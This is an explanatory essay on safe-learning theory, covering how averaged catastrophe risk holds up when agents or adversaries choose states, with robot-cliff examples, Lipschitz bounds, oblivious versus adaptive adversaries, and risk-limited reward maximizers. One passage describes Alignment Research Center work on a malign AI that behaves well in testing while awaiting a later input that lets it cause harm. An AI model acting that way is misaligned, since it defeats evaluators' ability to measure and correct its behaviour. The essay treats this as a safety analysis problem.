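# When optimizers and adversaries choose the state: what averaged catastrophe risk still guarantees

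## Catastrophe as a yes-or-no function, and how averaging smooths it

In the theory of safe machine learning, a catastrophe is an outcome that nothing done afterwards can repair or make up for, such as a robot driving off a cliff or a patient dying on the operating table. Researchers would like to prove, before anyone deploys a system, that such outcomes will be rare. Many of their proofs bound the average chance of catastrophe, for example over random errors in the system's movements or over a random sample of the situations it might meet. But situations do not always come at random. An agent may choose to go near the cliff because it earns more reward there, and an attacker may choose situations that make the robot likely to fall. A bound on the average can then be correct and still give little protection.

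### States and the catastrophe set

A state is a description of a system's situation that is complete enough to determine whether the irreparable outcome occurs. For a robot on a straight track, the state can be a single number, its position. For an AI assistant that suggests engineering designs, it can be the text of the project description. The catastrophe set C contains every state in which the irreparable outcome occurs, and the catastrophe indicator is the function that equals 1 on C and 0 everywhere else. If the catastrophe is the robot falling off an edge, the indicator is 0 when the robot is one millimetre from the edge, just as it is when the robot is a kilometre away.

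Authors differ about what belongs in C. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) include any irreparable harm, such as serious medical errors and wrecked vehicles. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* reserves "catastrophe" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, and excludes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. The mathematics is the same either way, since a larger C only raises the risk figures.

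Any such figure also depends on the base distribution, written μ, which is the distribution of states under which the failure rate was measured or assumed. The Alignment Research Center imagines an engineering assistant and a detector that outputs 1 when a suggested action would cause large-scale harm. The probability of catastrophe is the probability that the detector outputs 1 on a project description drawn at random from a stated distribution, so it changes with the distribution even when the assistant stays the same.

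Two more terms concern nearness. A distance assigns to every pair of states a number for how far apart they are; on a line it is just the gap between the two positions. Where states are not places, somebody has to choose a measure of similarity to do the job. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′) for all states x and x′.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the most that f can change per unit of distance. If a risk has L = 0.1 per metre, two states a metre apart differ in risk by at most 0.1.

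The catastrophe indicator on a line has no Lipschitz constant. For any L, there are two states on opposite sides of the edge that are less than 1/L apart. The indicator differs by 1 between them, but a Lipschitz constant of L would require a difference of less than 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with a known Lipschitz constant, explains that the same is true of any classifier that ever changes its answer, because the answer changes abruptly at the boundary between two classes.

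### A robot near a cliff

Put a robot on a line, with a cliff at every position x ≥ 0, so that C is the set of all non-negative numbers. The robot aims for position x, but its wheels slip, and it ends up at x + σZ. Here Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and σ, the noise width, is the standard deviation of the slip. The robot falls if x + σZ ≥ 0, that is, if Z ≥ −x/σ. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the probability of this is

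R(x) = Φ(x/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most z. R is the smoothed risk: the average of the catastrophe indicator over the places where the robot might come to rest. For a noise width of 10 centimetres it takes these values.

| Aim point | Indicator at the aim point | Smoothed risk R | Rise in R per further centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm before the edge | 0 | 0.0000003 | practically none |
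| 30 cm before | 0 | 0.00135 | 0.04 percentage points |
| 20 cm before | 0 | 0.023 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 10 cm before | 0 | 0.16 | 2.4 percentage points |
| at the edge | 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 percentage points |
| 10 cm past it | 1 | 0.84 | 2.4 percentage points |

Averaging turns the jump into a slope. The slope is steepest at the edge, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, which is the Lipschitz constant of R. Doubling the noise width halves this maximum slope, but more noise also raises the risk on the safe side of the edge. With σ at 20 centimetres, a robot that aims 30 centimetres short of the edge falls with probability 0.067, about fifty times the figure in the table.

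A straight edge produces the steepest smoothed risk. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) give the derivation in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*, for functions with values between 0 and 1 and a noise width of 1. The slope of the smoothed function at x in a given direction is the average product of two quantities, the original function's value at x plus noise and the noise's component in that direction. This average is largest when the function is 1 wherever the component is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. That function is a cliff with a straight edge, and the average is then 1/√(2π). So however jagged the catastrophe set, and however many dimensions the state has, Gaussian noise of width σ leaves a smoothed risk no steeper than the robot's.

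The result also depends little on the edge being perfectly sharp. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer bound for functions that already have a finite Lipschitz constant before noise is added. Suppose the cliff edge crumbles, so that the chance of falling rises evenly from 0 to 1 across a strip one centimetre wide. With σ at 10 centimetres, the paper's formula gives a steepest slope of 3.988 per metre, compared with 3.989 for the sharp edge.

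### Why theorists want the slope

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" for an agent that learns only from its own experience. The agent must choose between two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which from what it has seen so far. It can find out only by trying, and it may get just one try. To do better than guess, the agent needs some way to apply knowledge from states it understands to states it has never visited.

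If risk has Lipschitz constant L and equals r at x, then it is at most r + Ld at distance d from x. The robot can compute this bound from its noise width and its current risk, without knowing where the cliff is or what shape it has. For example, if the noise width is 10 centimetres and the risk at the present aim point is 0.00135, then the risk at an aim point one centimetre away is at most about 0.04.

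There is a tighter version. Brau and colleagues restate an earlier result: the function Φ⁻¹(R(x)), which converts a risk back into a position on the bell curve, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any catastrophe set whatever. A risk of 0.00135 sits at −3 on that scale, so one centimetre away the position is at most −2.9 and the risk at most 0.0019. A full noise width away the risk is at most 0.023, where the cruder bound would allow 0.40. (Randomized smoothing, a method that protects classifiers by adding noise to their inputs, rests on the same fact.)

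The bare indicator doesn't support this kind of inference. If it equals 0 at 30 centimetres from the edge, we still can't infer its value at 29 centimetres, or at 1 centimetre. An impossibility theorem by Plaut and colleagues shows how serious this limitation is. In the theorem's setting, an agent faces a long series of states drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. One action is right everywhere except in a single short interval, where the other action is right, and one wrong action is a catastrophe. The agent can ask a mentor, a trusted supervisor who demonstrates the right action, but only in a vanishing fraction of rounds.

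With a million rounds and 99 questions, the proof cuts the line into 10,000 intervals and makes one of them, chosen at random, the exception. The agent can ask in at most 99 intervals, so it has about a 99% chance of never asking in the exceptional one. About a hundred of the million states land there. If the agent keeps to the usual action, it errs on the first of those visits, and if it gambles on the unusual action elsewhere, it almost certainly errs there. By the proof's bound, the chance of catastrophe is then at least 98.8%, although the mentor's policy is perfectly safe. The agent fails even though the states come at random rather than from an adversary, because one state holds no information about its neighbours.

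Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization, roughly that an action the mentor approved in a similar state is nearly as safe in the present one. This assumption is not enough by itself, since they prove a second impossibility result in which it holds, but their positive results would not hold without it or some substitute.

They also note that the slope is hard to measure, because in the real world one observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was. A robot that has come back ten times from 30 centimetres has ten observations of zero but no measurement of R. Estimating the smoothed risk therefore requires a model of the noise, or far more trials than most dangerous systems could survive.

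### Three things that people average over

So far, the average has been over noise in carrying out an action. The robot picks an aim point, and then a new random slip occurs each time it acts.

The same formula applies when states arrive at random. If the robot doesn't aim but a lorry sets it down at a spot scattered around x, again with standard deviation σ, the probability that it lands past the edge is Φ(x/σ). More often, the base distribution covers the whole range of cases a system might meet, so the average is a single failure rate that doesn't depend on x. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate a probability of this type for its engineering assistant.

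Not knowing where the edge is can also produce this curve. The robot might move with perfect precision but have a poor map, which places the edge near 0 with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The probability that the robot's position x is past the edge is again Φ(x/σ), but here it is a degree of belief about one fixed cliff rather than a frequency.

The difference appears when the robot goes to a point 30 centimetres before the presumed edge a thousand times, at a risk of 0.00135 per visit. If the risk comes from slipping wheels, the slips are independent and the chance of at least one fall is about 74%. If it comes from the poor map, the chance of a fall over all thousand visits is still 0.00135, because the edge does not move between visits. So a smoothed risk is hard to interpret without knowing what it averages over.

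### Who or what picks the state

The selector is whatever picks the state. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues calls it an "adversary" and formally defines it as any rule that takes the history so far and returns a probability distribution for the next state, along with the correct action there. The rule need not be hostile or even depend on the history. Three kinds of selector matter here.

Chance is the mildest way to choose the state. States then come from the base distribution regardless of what the agent does or where the catastrophe set lies, so a measured failure rate still describes how often failures occur.

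A reward-maximizing agent seeks reward rather than C itself, but if the best berries grow at the cliff's edge, it will spend its time near the edge. The agent can also influence its states without choosing them outright. In the main theorem of the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, each state depends on the previous state and action, so the agent's current actions help determine which states it faces later.

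An adversary searches directly for states in C. This problem is well documented for image classifiers, where Brau and colleagues observe that the small input changes that make a network fail take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. They add that their analysis does not require intent. The same is true of selectors in general, since a search procedure that happens to favour states in C does as much damage as a malicious one. The Alignment Research Center raises a similar worry about deployed AI systems, whose users may happen on inputs that no tester considered, or may search for bad ones with more resources than the testers had. A failure rate on a fixed distribution might therefore be a very poor guide to the rate in practice.

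Suppose the lorry sets the robot down at a uniformly random point on a 100-metre stretch, of which the last 10 centimetres lie past the edge. The average risk is exactly 0.1%. If an adversary tells the driver where to stop, the robot falls every time, even though the average risk over uniformly random drops is still 0.1%. In practice, an agent or adversary usually has less freedom than this, and guarantees usually have more structure than a single rate. How much does a bound on average risk, derived for states that nobody chose, imply about states that an agent or adversary did choose?

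## Whether the noise comes before or after the choice

A bound on average risk may or may not hold for a state that a selector chooses, depending mostly on whether the choice comes before or after the noise is drawn. The average is still accurate if the selector must choose before the draw, but the true risk may be far higher if it can see the noise first.

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

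1. The smoothed risk R is low in the states under consideration.
2. A selector picks the state.
3. The selector knows or controls whatever R averages over.
4. So the risk it can reach is the value of the catastrophe indicator, 0 or 1, and a low R gives no protection.

The low-risk premise has to hold for each state the selector can reach, and a low average over a stretch of states doesn't establish that. The lorry driver's stretch had a low average risk, but the adversary picked a spot past the edge, and the timing of the noise played no part in that failure.

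A harder case is one where the smoothed risk is low everywhere. Suppose one tile in a floor of a thousand gives way under a person's weight, and the bad tile is equally likely to be any of them. Every tile then has a smoothed risk of 0.001. An adversary with the builder's plan can lead a visitor onto the bad tile, so the risk is 1. But if a machine picks the bad tile at random after the visitor has stepped, the plan is useless and the risk is 0.001 wherever the adversary leads the visitor. R is the same function in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

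The premise that a selector picks the state is often only partly true, since most agents and attackers have limited freedom. But even an adversary with complete freedom to pick a tile gains no advantage against the machine. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about knowledge and control.

### The inequality behind the argument

Let h(x, z) equal 1 if choice x ends in catastrophe when the random part turns out to be z, and 0 otherwise. For the robot, x is the aim point, z is the slip, and h is the catastrophe indicator at x + z. Write E for the average over z. Then

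max over x of E[h(x, z)] ≤ E[max over x of h(x, z)].

The proof starts with any fixed choice x. For every z, h(x, z) is at most the largest value that any choice achieves against that z, because x is one of the choices. Averaging over z shows that E[h(x, z)] is at most the average of those largest values. That average doesn't depend on x, so the bound holds for every x, including the one that maximizes E[h(x, z)]. Dommel and Pichler (2021), in *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming*, prove the corresponding inequality for minimizing a cost, and changing the sign of h turns one into the other.

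Each side represents a different order of moves. On the left, the selector picks x before z is drawn at random, so an adversary can achieve at most the highest smoothed risk among the permitted states. On the right, the selector sees z before picking x. For the floor, the left side is 0.001 and the right side is 1.

The selector can reach the right-hand value only if it can make different choices for different draws. Dommel and Pichler show that the two sides of their inequality are equal once the permitted strategies include rules that switch between choices based on what the selector has observed.

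Partial knowledge gives a risk in between. If the adversary learns only some clue k about the random part, the same proof, applied twice, gives

max over x of E[h] ≤ E[max over x of E[h | k]] ≤ E[max over x of h],

where E[h | k] is the average over whatever the clue leaves open. An adversary who knows only which quarter of the floor holds the bad tile can raise the risk from 0.001 to 0.004. The pessimistic conclusion, that the risk is 0 or 1, therefore needs a selector who knows everything that R averages over.

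Computer scientists have studied the same question for online algorithms, which must answer each request before knowing the later ones. When such an algorithm makes random choices, Albers's *Online algorithms* says "the crucial question" is whether an adversary may see their outcome before making further requests. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) shows how much depends on the answer. One of its examples is a computer whose fast memory holds K pages, and which must decide what to throw out when a program asks for a page that isn't there. The paper compares the computer's performance with that of the best possible schedule made knowing every request in advance.

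An "oblivious" adversary knows the algorithm but must fix all its requests in advance, without knowing the algorithm's random choices. If memory holds K pages, a randomized algorithm can keep its expected number of page faults (requests for pages not in memory) to about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K times the minimum possible against this adversary, which is 5.2 times for K = 100. No algorithm without randomness can guarantee better than 100 times the minimum. Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomness gives no advantage against the strongest adversary they consider, which sees each answer before making the next request and works out its own best schedule at the end. Even a randomized algorithm therefore can't guarantee better than 100 times against that adversary.

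This adversary sees the results of earlier coin tosses but not future ones. The earlier tosses determine which pages are in memory, so the adversary can request one that is missing. If the results of random choices affect later steps, the choices protect the algorithm only until the adversary sees those results.

### Noise drawn after the choice

The robot of the cliff example aims first and slips afterwards. Its smoothed risk is then simply its true risk. If the rules allow it to aim no closer than 30 centimetres from the edge, and the noise width is 10 centimetres, it falls with probability at most 0.00135 on each attempt, whoever picked the aim point and for whatever reason. An adversary may know exactly where the cliff is and how the wheels behave on average, and still can't do better. (Randomized smoothing gets its certificates from this order of moves.)

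The bound is per attempt, though, and the risk adds up if an adversary can send the robot out again and again.

The slips must also be independent from one run to the next. Suppose the error comes from a badly fitted wheel that pulls each robot to one side by a fixed distance, which varies from robot to robot. Before anyone has watched a particular robot, its pull is as random as any slip. After one run, an observer knows the pull, so on the second run the adversary chooses already knowing the noise. The noise width measured across many robots would be the same whether each robot's error changes on every run or stays fixed, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether the noise comes before or after the choice.

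### Noise the selector can see beforehand

Now suppose the slip is equally likely to be any distance up to r = 10 centimetres in either direction, and an adversary knows each slip before it happens, perhaps because the slip depends on how wet the floor is and the adversary can see the floor. The adversary can either send the robot or wait for another draw.

At an aim point 8 centimetres before the edge, the average risk is 10%, since only slips of 8 to 10 centimetres towards the cliff are large enough. The adversary waits for one of these, which takes ten draws on average, and then sends the robot, which falls for certain. At 12 centimetres no slip is large enough, so waiting doesn't help the adversary. In general, a patient adversary can cause a catastrophe from x exactly when some point of C lies within distance r of x. The risk it can reach again jumps from 0 to 1, but now at a distance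 r before the real edge, instead of rising gradually from 10 centimetres before the edge to 10 centimetres past it.

Averaging is still useful when slips have a largest size r, because a robot that stays more than r away from the catastrophe set is safe under either order of moves. Within r of the set, a low average risk doesn't guarantee safety against an adversary who sees the slip before choosing. Normally distributed slips have no largest size, so no such r exists. At a distance of 30 centimetres, about one draw in 740 produces a slip large enough to cause a fall. An adversary who can see a hundred draws succeeds about 13% of the time, and one who can wait indefinitely always succeeds eventually.

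Seeing the slip in advance helps the adversary only if its best choice depends on the slip, as when it can choose when to send the robot, or choose between two cliffs on opposite sides of a path. If it must send the robot at once and can choose only how far from a single straight edge to aim, the closest permitted point is best whatever the slip, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. An adversary that controls the slip, say by greasing the wheels, doesn't have to wait for a favorable one.

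A well-meaning agent can use the same information to stay safe. It sends the robot to the 8-centimetre point only when the coming slip is harmless, so the risk there falls from 10% to 0. In general, by the inequality for minimization, the average of the lowest risk is at most the lowest average risk. Information about the noise therefore never makes an agent that wants to avoid C worse off, provided it can ignore the information.

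The careful agent must still have some choices left when the information arrives. *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) studies two-stage decisions, in which some variables are fixed before the random data are known and others are chosen afterwards. Its example is a newspaper seller who buys stock in the morning and decides during the day how much of it to sell. If she buys 100 copies of one paper, she can earn 250 euros in 100 minutes. If she also buys 100 copies of a second paper, whose publisher takes back unsold copies at full price, she can still do that, but she also has other options if her priorities change. Similarly, a robot that stops well short of the cliff can wait to see how slippery the floor is, while one already moving at full speed may learn of the ice too late to use the information.

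### Ignorance about where the edge is

Suppose a cliff edge lies somewhere between 0 and 10 metres along a track, and we have no reason to think any one place is more likely than another. A robot standing at x metres has fallen if the edge is at or before x. Our degree of belief that it has fallen is x/10, so the smoothed risk is 10% at 1 metre and rises by 10 percentage points per metre, which looks like a gentle slope.

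The edge is already in one place, so no robot actually faces that 10% risk. A robot at 1 metre is safe if the edge is at 4 metres and certain to fall if it is at half a metre. In the first case, an informed adversary will send the robot to 4 metres. For anyone who knows where the edge is, the risk at each point is 0 or 1, and all three premises of the pessimistic argument can hold even when the robot moves with perfect precision and the adversary controls only where it stands.

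Engineers call uncertainty of this kind epistemic, and chance variation aleatory. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and as aleatory otherwise. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture on risk assessment for nuclear power plants, gives the example of a crack in a weld, whose growth depends on local conditions such as copper content. Those conditions are a matter of chance when the weld is sampled at random, but somebody could in principle find out what they are in a particular weld.

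This argument depends on what the selector knows, not what the modeller knows. Designers may treat wheel slip as irreducible chance even though someone with a map of the wet patches can predict it quite well. The NRC lecture lists sabotage and terrorism among the known sources of incompleteness in risk assessments, along with design errors and operators' mistaken actions.

In the Alignment Research Center's work on rare failures, the informed selector may be the AI system itself. The researchers consider a malign system that behaves well in testing but knows it will later receive an input that offers a good opportunity for harm. The input might contain the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the system expects people to solve later. If the testers don't know of this input, or can't produce it, the failure rate they measure doesn't show what the system will do. The Alignment Research Center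 therefore hopes for estimates based on understanding future inputs "as well as the AI system" does. This condition is demanding, but the inequality shows why something like it is necessary, since any knowledge the system has and the testers lack can create a gap between the average risk and the risk the system can reach.

Ignorance and chance often occur together. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure that fails when its load exceeds its resistance. If the resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, the failure probability is 0.0027. They point out that engineers seldom know these means and deviations exactly, so the failure probability is itself uncertain.

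Suppose half of all such structures have a mean resistance of 45 and half have 55. Their failure probabilities are 0.0101 and 0.0006, with an average of 0.0054. A selector who can tell the two types apart can send people to a weak structure and nearly double their risk, but can't raise it to 1, because the remaining variation in load and resistance is settled only after the selector chooses.

Averaging over ignorance also means that failures are correlated. If a hundred robots stood at the 1-metre mark and each had an independent 10% risk, about ten would fall. But if they all face the same edge and its position is unknown, either all of them fall or none does.

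| | Independent risks of 10% | One unknown edge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of falls | 10 | 10 |
| Probability that none falls | 0.003% | 90% |
| Probability that all 100 fall | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10% |

The NRC lecture has a formula that covers both columns, given there for a coin of unknown bias. If f is the chance of heads on one toss and π(f) expresses our beliefs about f, then the probability of n heads in m tosses is

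∫ (m choose n) fⁿ (1 − f)ᵐ⁻ⁿ π(f) df.

For independent robots, f is certain to be 0.1, while for robots at an unknown edge, f is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9. The mean number of falls is the same in both cases, but almost everything else about the distribution of falls differs. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* simulates a less extreme case, in which cracks grow through a pipe wall. Separating ignorance from chance left the mean probability of a leak unchanged but gave very different upper and lower bounds.

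Whether the shared edge is better or worse than independent risks depends on what we count as the catastrophe. If a single fall is irreparable, the shared edge is much better, because the chance of disaster is 10% instead of near certainty. But the shared edge is a serious danger if the irreparable outcome is losing the whole fleet, while independent risks then pose practically no danger. The question also arises in nuclear safety, where the NRC began research into whether identical components standing side by side fail independently or together in an earthquake, after specialists had worried about the existing method for years without agreeing on how to improve it.

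Shared ignorance also helps a careful operator, who can send one robot to the 1-metre mark first and keep the other 99 back. If it survives, the mark is safe for all of them. Scouting this way cuts the expected number of losses from 10 to 0.1. If slips were independent, the operator would learn nothing about the second robot's chances from the first one's survival. Scouting is an option only if the operator can accept losing the scout.

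### How far real noise helps

One objection is that the world contains plenty of real noise. No attacker can position a robot with atomic precision, and if some imprecision always enters after the choice, then the smooth risk is the real one and the sharp edge exists only in the mathematics.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, study adversaries who choose inputs that random noise, such as measurement error, then perturbs slightly. The adversary knows every earlier input but not the coming perturbation. In their example, a learner tries to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1. An adversary with unlimited precision can always pick a point inside the interval where the cut-off might still be, and so force mistakes forever, even though the interval halves each time. If the noise instead keeps each point's probability density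 to at most 100 times that of a uniform draw, the adversary can't be sure of hitting the interval after seven halvings, when it is narrower than 0.01. After fourteen, the probability of hitting it is at most about 0.6%.

But the noise has to affect what the selector chooses. Wheels can slip after a movement is chosen, but a project description sent to an AI assistant normally arrives exactly as its author typed it. A tester can average over random changes to such descriptions, but that average doesn't describe what happens to an attacker's text unless someone makes the same random changes to it when the assistant is in use.

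Real noise can also shrink. A robot with a camera can notice a slip and correct it before coming to rest, and engineers generally try to make such feedback as good as possible. The steepest slope of the smoothed risk is about 0.4/σ, where σ is the noise width, so it increases as the noise shrinks.

| Noise width σ | Steepest slope of R, per metre | Distance from edge at which R = 0.00135 | R one centimetre further towards the cliff |
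|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 4 | 30 cm | 0.0019 |
| 1 cm | 40 | 3 cm | 0.023 |
| 1 mm | 400 | 3 mm | practically 1 |

The smoothed risk is real in every row, and the bound based on its slope is correct. In the last row, though, the guarantee is of little use to anyone who can't measure positions to within a few millimetres. Reducing σ from 10 centimetres to 1 through better control makes a robot that stays at 30 centimetres far safer. But the danger returns if the selector uses the extra precision to go closer to the edge, and an agent that earns more reward there has an incentive to do so.

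## Agents that maximize reward up to a risk limit

An agent can be dangerous without seeking a catastrophe if what it seeks lies close to one. Suppose the robot near the cliff picks berries, and the berries get better all the way to the edge. Its designers let it aim only at points x where the smoothed risk R(x) is at most 0.001. The wheels slip after the robot has chosen its aim point, so the risk of a single step never exceeds the limit. But over a long run, this robot is far more likely to fall than one that wanders under the same rule, and it is much more vulnerable to errors in its map and risk estimates.

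### Standing at the limit

Reward and risk both rise towards the edge, so the best permitted aim point is where the risk is exactly 0.001. Since R(x) = Φ(x/σ) and Φ(−3.09) = 0.001, the robot aims 3.09 noise widths from the edge, or 31 centimetres if σ is 10 centimetres. It saturates the limit, meaning it uses its full risk allowance at every step.

Compare a robot that doesn't care about berries and passes through states with an average risk of one in a million. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one fall is

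- 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% for the berry picker
- 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.1% for the wanderer.

If the designers tested the rule on the wanderer and then introduced berries, falls would become about 630 times as common, even though both robots always obey the rule.

Whether the robot uses its full risk limit depends on the reward. If the best berries grow two metres back from the edge, the robot stays there and the limit has no effect. Replacing the limit with a penalty for falling doesn't make much difference. Suppose reward rises by one unit per noise width as the robot moves forward, and a fall subtracts w units. The robot moves forward until another small step would add as much expected loss as reward, which happens where w times the height of the bell curve equals 1. A penalty of 297 units puts it 3.09 noise widths from the edge, the same place as the limit did. A penalty of a million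 units only moves it back to 5.08.

The designers could instead limit the risk over the whole run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of humanoid and flying robots, shows how to do this with an ordinary limit on expected total cost. Suppose a run passes through n states and the designers want the probability of entering any unsafe state to be at most δ. They assign a cost of 1 − δ/n to each unsafe state and −δ/n to each safe one. If N of the states are unsafe, the total cost is N − δ, so requiring its expected value to be at most 0 keeps the expected value of N at or below δ. The probability that N is at least 1 can't exceed the expected value of N, so it is also at most δ.

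With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the average allowance is one in a million per step, and a robot that takes the same risk at every step stands 4.75 noise widths from the edge. It gives up only 17 centimetres of berries for a thousandfold reduction in risk. It must give up more under the many learning algorithms that discount the future. These weight a fall at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1, so late falls hardly count. To keep the guarantee exact, the paper shrinks the allowance. With 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, its formula lowers the allowance from δ/1,000 to about δ/2,300,000.

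### Limits on the average and limits on every state

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, researchers usually express safety as a limit on expected total cost, averaged over the starting state and the noise. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit and points out that it does not bound the cost of every individual run.

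A reward-seeking agent can exploit a limit on average risk by taking large risks in a few places. Suppose the berry picker starts from one of 1,000 equally likely places. At 999 of them it stays well back from the drop, but at the last one it jumps for a basket of excellent berries hanging over the edge. Its average risk is 0.001, so it satisfies the limit. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes more generally that even the best policy under such a limit can include individual runs that break the safety condition. Anyone who can choose the starting place can raise the risk from 0.001 to 1. If the limit applied to each starting place separately, that choice could not raise the risk above the limit.

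Several recent methods therefore impose a condition on every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a function h, positive in unsafe states, to be at most 0 at every time step, and *Safe Score Matching* does the same. Both papers assume that the present state and action completely determine the next state. Without that assumption the condition can be impossible to meet, as for the robot at the cliff, which runs some risk wherever it aims.

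*MDPO* (2026), a method for training dexterous robots, puts the state-wise condition in a form that ordinary algorithms can handle. At each step, it counts only the amount, if any, by which the current cost exceeds the highest cost so far in the run. These amounts add up to the highest cost in the run. A discounted sum of costs, none larger than M, is at most M/(1 − γ). So if the paper's limit on the highest cost is at most 1 − γ times the ordinary limit on discounted total cost, every policy that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second.

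If the cost is the catastrophe indicator, its maximum over a run is 1 if the robot ever falls and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected maximum is the probability of at least one fall. Limiting this probability is sensible, but it is an average over runs and starting places, so the robot that jumps from one place in a thousand still passes. It is therefore worth checking what a "state-wise" method averages over before relying on the name.

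*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) defines safety separately for each starting state. A state is safe at level α if some policy starting there keeps the system within the allowed states forever with probability at least α. The paper's proof shows that, in a system with finitely many states, the probability of staying safe forever equals the probability of reaching a state from which the system can remain safe with certainty. An agent that takes a constant risk at every step, however small, never reaches such a state and eventually leaves the allowed states with probability 1.

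### Better control with the same bad map

Suppose the robot's map places the edge half a metre too far away. The robot still aims 3.09 noise widths short of the mapped edge, so its true risk depends on how precisely it moves.

| | σ = 1 m | σ = 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Aim point relative to the edge on the map | 3.09 m before | 0.309 m before |
| Aim point relative to the true edge | 2.59 m before | 0.191 m past |
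| The same distance in noise widths | 2.59 before | 1.91 past |
| True risk per step | Φ(−2.59) = 0.5% | Φ(1.91) = 97% |

Making the wheels ten times as precise raises the risk about 200-fold. In general, if the edge is closer than the map shows by a distance e, the true risk is Φ(−3.09 + e/σ), so the error matters only relative to the noise width σ. Errors in the other direction don't compensate. If the true edge is equally likely to be half a metre closer or further away than the map shows, the precise robot's average risk is still about 49%.

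If the robot had kept its old distance of 3.09 metres after getting better wheels, it would be practically certain not to fall, even with the bad map. It originally kept that distance only because it was clumsy, but the distance also protected it from errors nobody knew about. A safety margin wider than the largest map error would restore that protection.

The same steepness also makes the permitted distance hard to compute. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) studies decisions that trade average performance against very rare disasters. Its worked example is finding the number that a standard normal draw Z exceeds with some tiny probability p. For the robot, this number is the closest permitted distance from the edge, measured in noise widths. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, starts with a guess x, estimates the slope of an objective at x from random samples, and takes a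 step downhill. In this example the slope is 1 − P(Z > x)/p. With p at one in 100,000, the slope is about −50,000 at x = 0, but it is between 0 and 1 whenever x is above the correct answer.

No single step size works well on both sides. When Lam and Meesena started from x = 0, a step size of 0.00001 made very slow progress. A step size of 0.0001 overshot to about 5.4 on the first step and then took far too long to return, while sizes of 0.001 and above completely disrupted the search. Starting from the cautious side worked reliably with a well-chosen step size and a sampling method designed for rare events. Without that method, the algorithm needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable.

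The version of *Safe Start* presented at NeurIPS 2025 attributes this to the "extreme sensitivity" of such objectives to the decision, which makes the usual analyses based on Lipschitz constants fail. The smoothed risk does have a Lipschitz constant, about 0.4/σ, but it describes the slope at the edge, where the risk is 0.5. Someone enforcing a limit of 0.001 needs to know by what factor a small error multiplies the risk. Moving half a noise width closer to the edge multiplies a risk of 0.001 by 4.8 and a risk of one in a million by about 10.5. A stricter limit therefore still makes the robot safer in absolute terms, but a given error in the map makes the risk exceed that limit by a larger factor.

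Lam and Meesena's result is about computation, not how agents behave. Still, their remedy of starting from an overly cautious decision seems even more appropriate outside a simulator, where a robot that overshoots the edge can't take another step.

### Choosing among estimates that contain errors

The robot with the bad map had one error, which could have been in either direction. An agent that compares many plans has a separate error in its estimate for each, and it tends to choose plans whose errors make them look good.

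Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst has an unbiased estimate of each, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 instead of the 0.22 first reported, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007).

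*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, derives the effect from the fact that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The same inequality governs the order of noise and choice, with estimation errors here replacing wheel slips. Because the agent responds to errors that already exist when it chooses, it is on the unfavourable side of the inequality, even though it doesn't know which estimates are wrong and isn't trying to exploit them.

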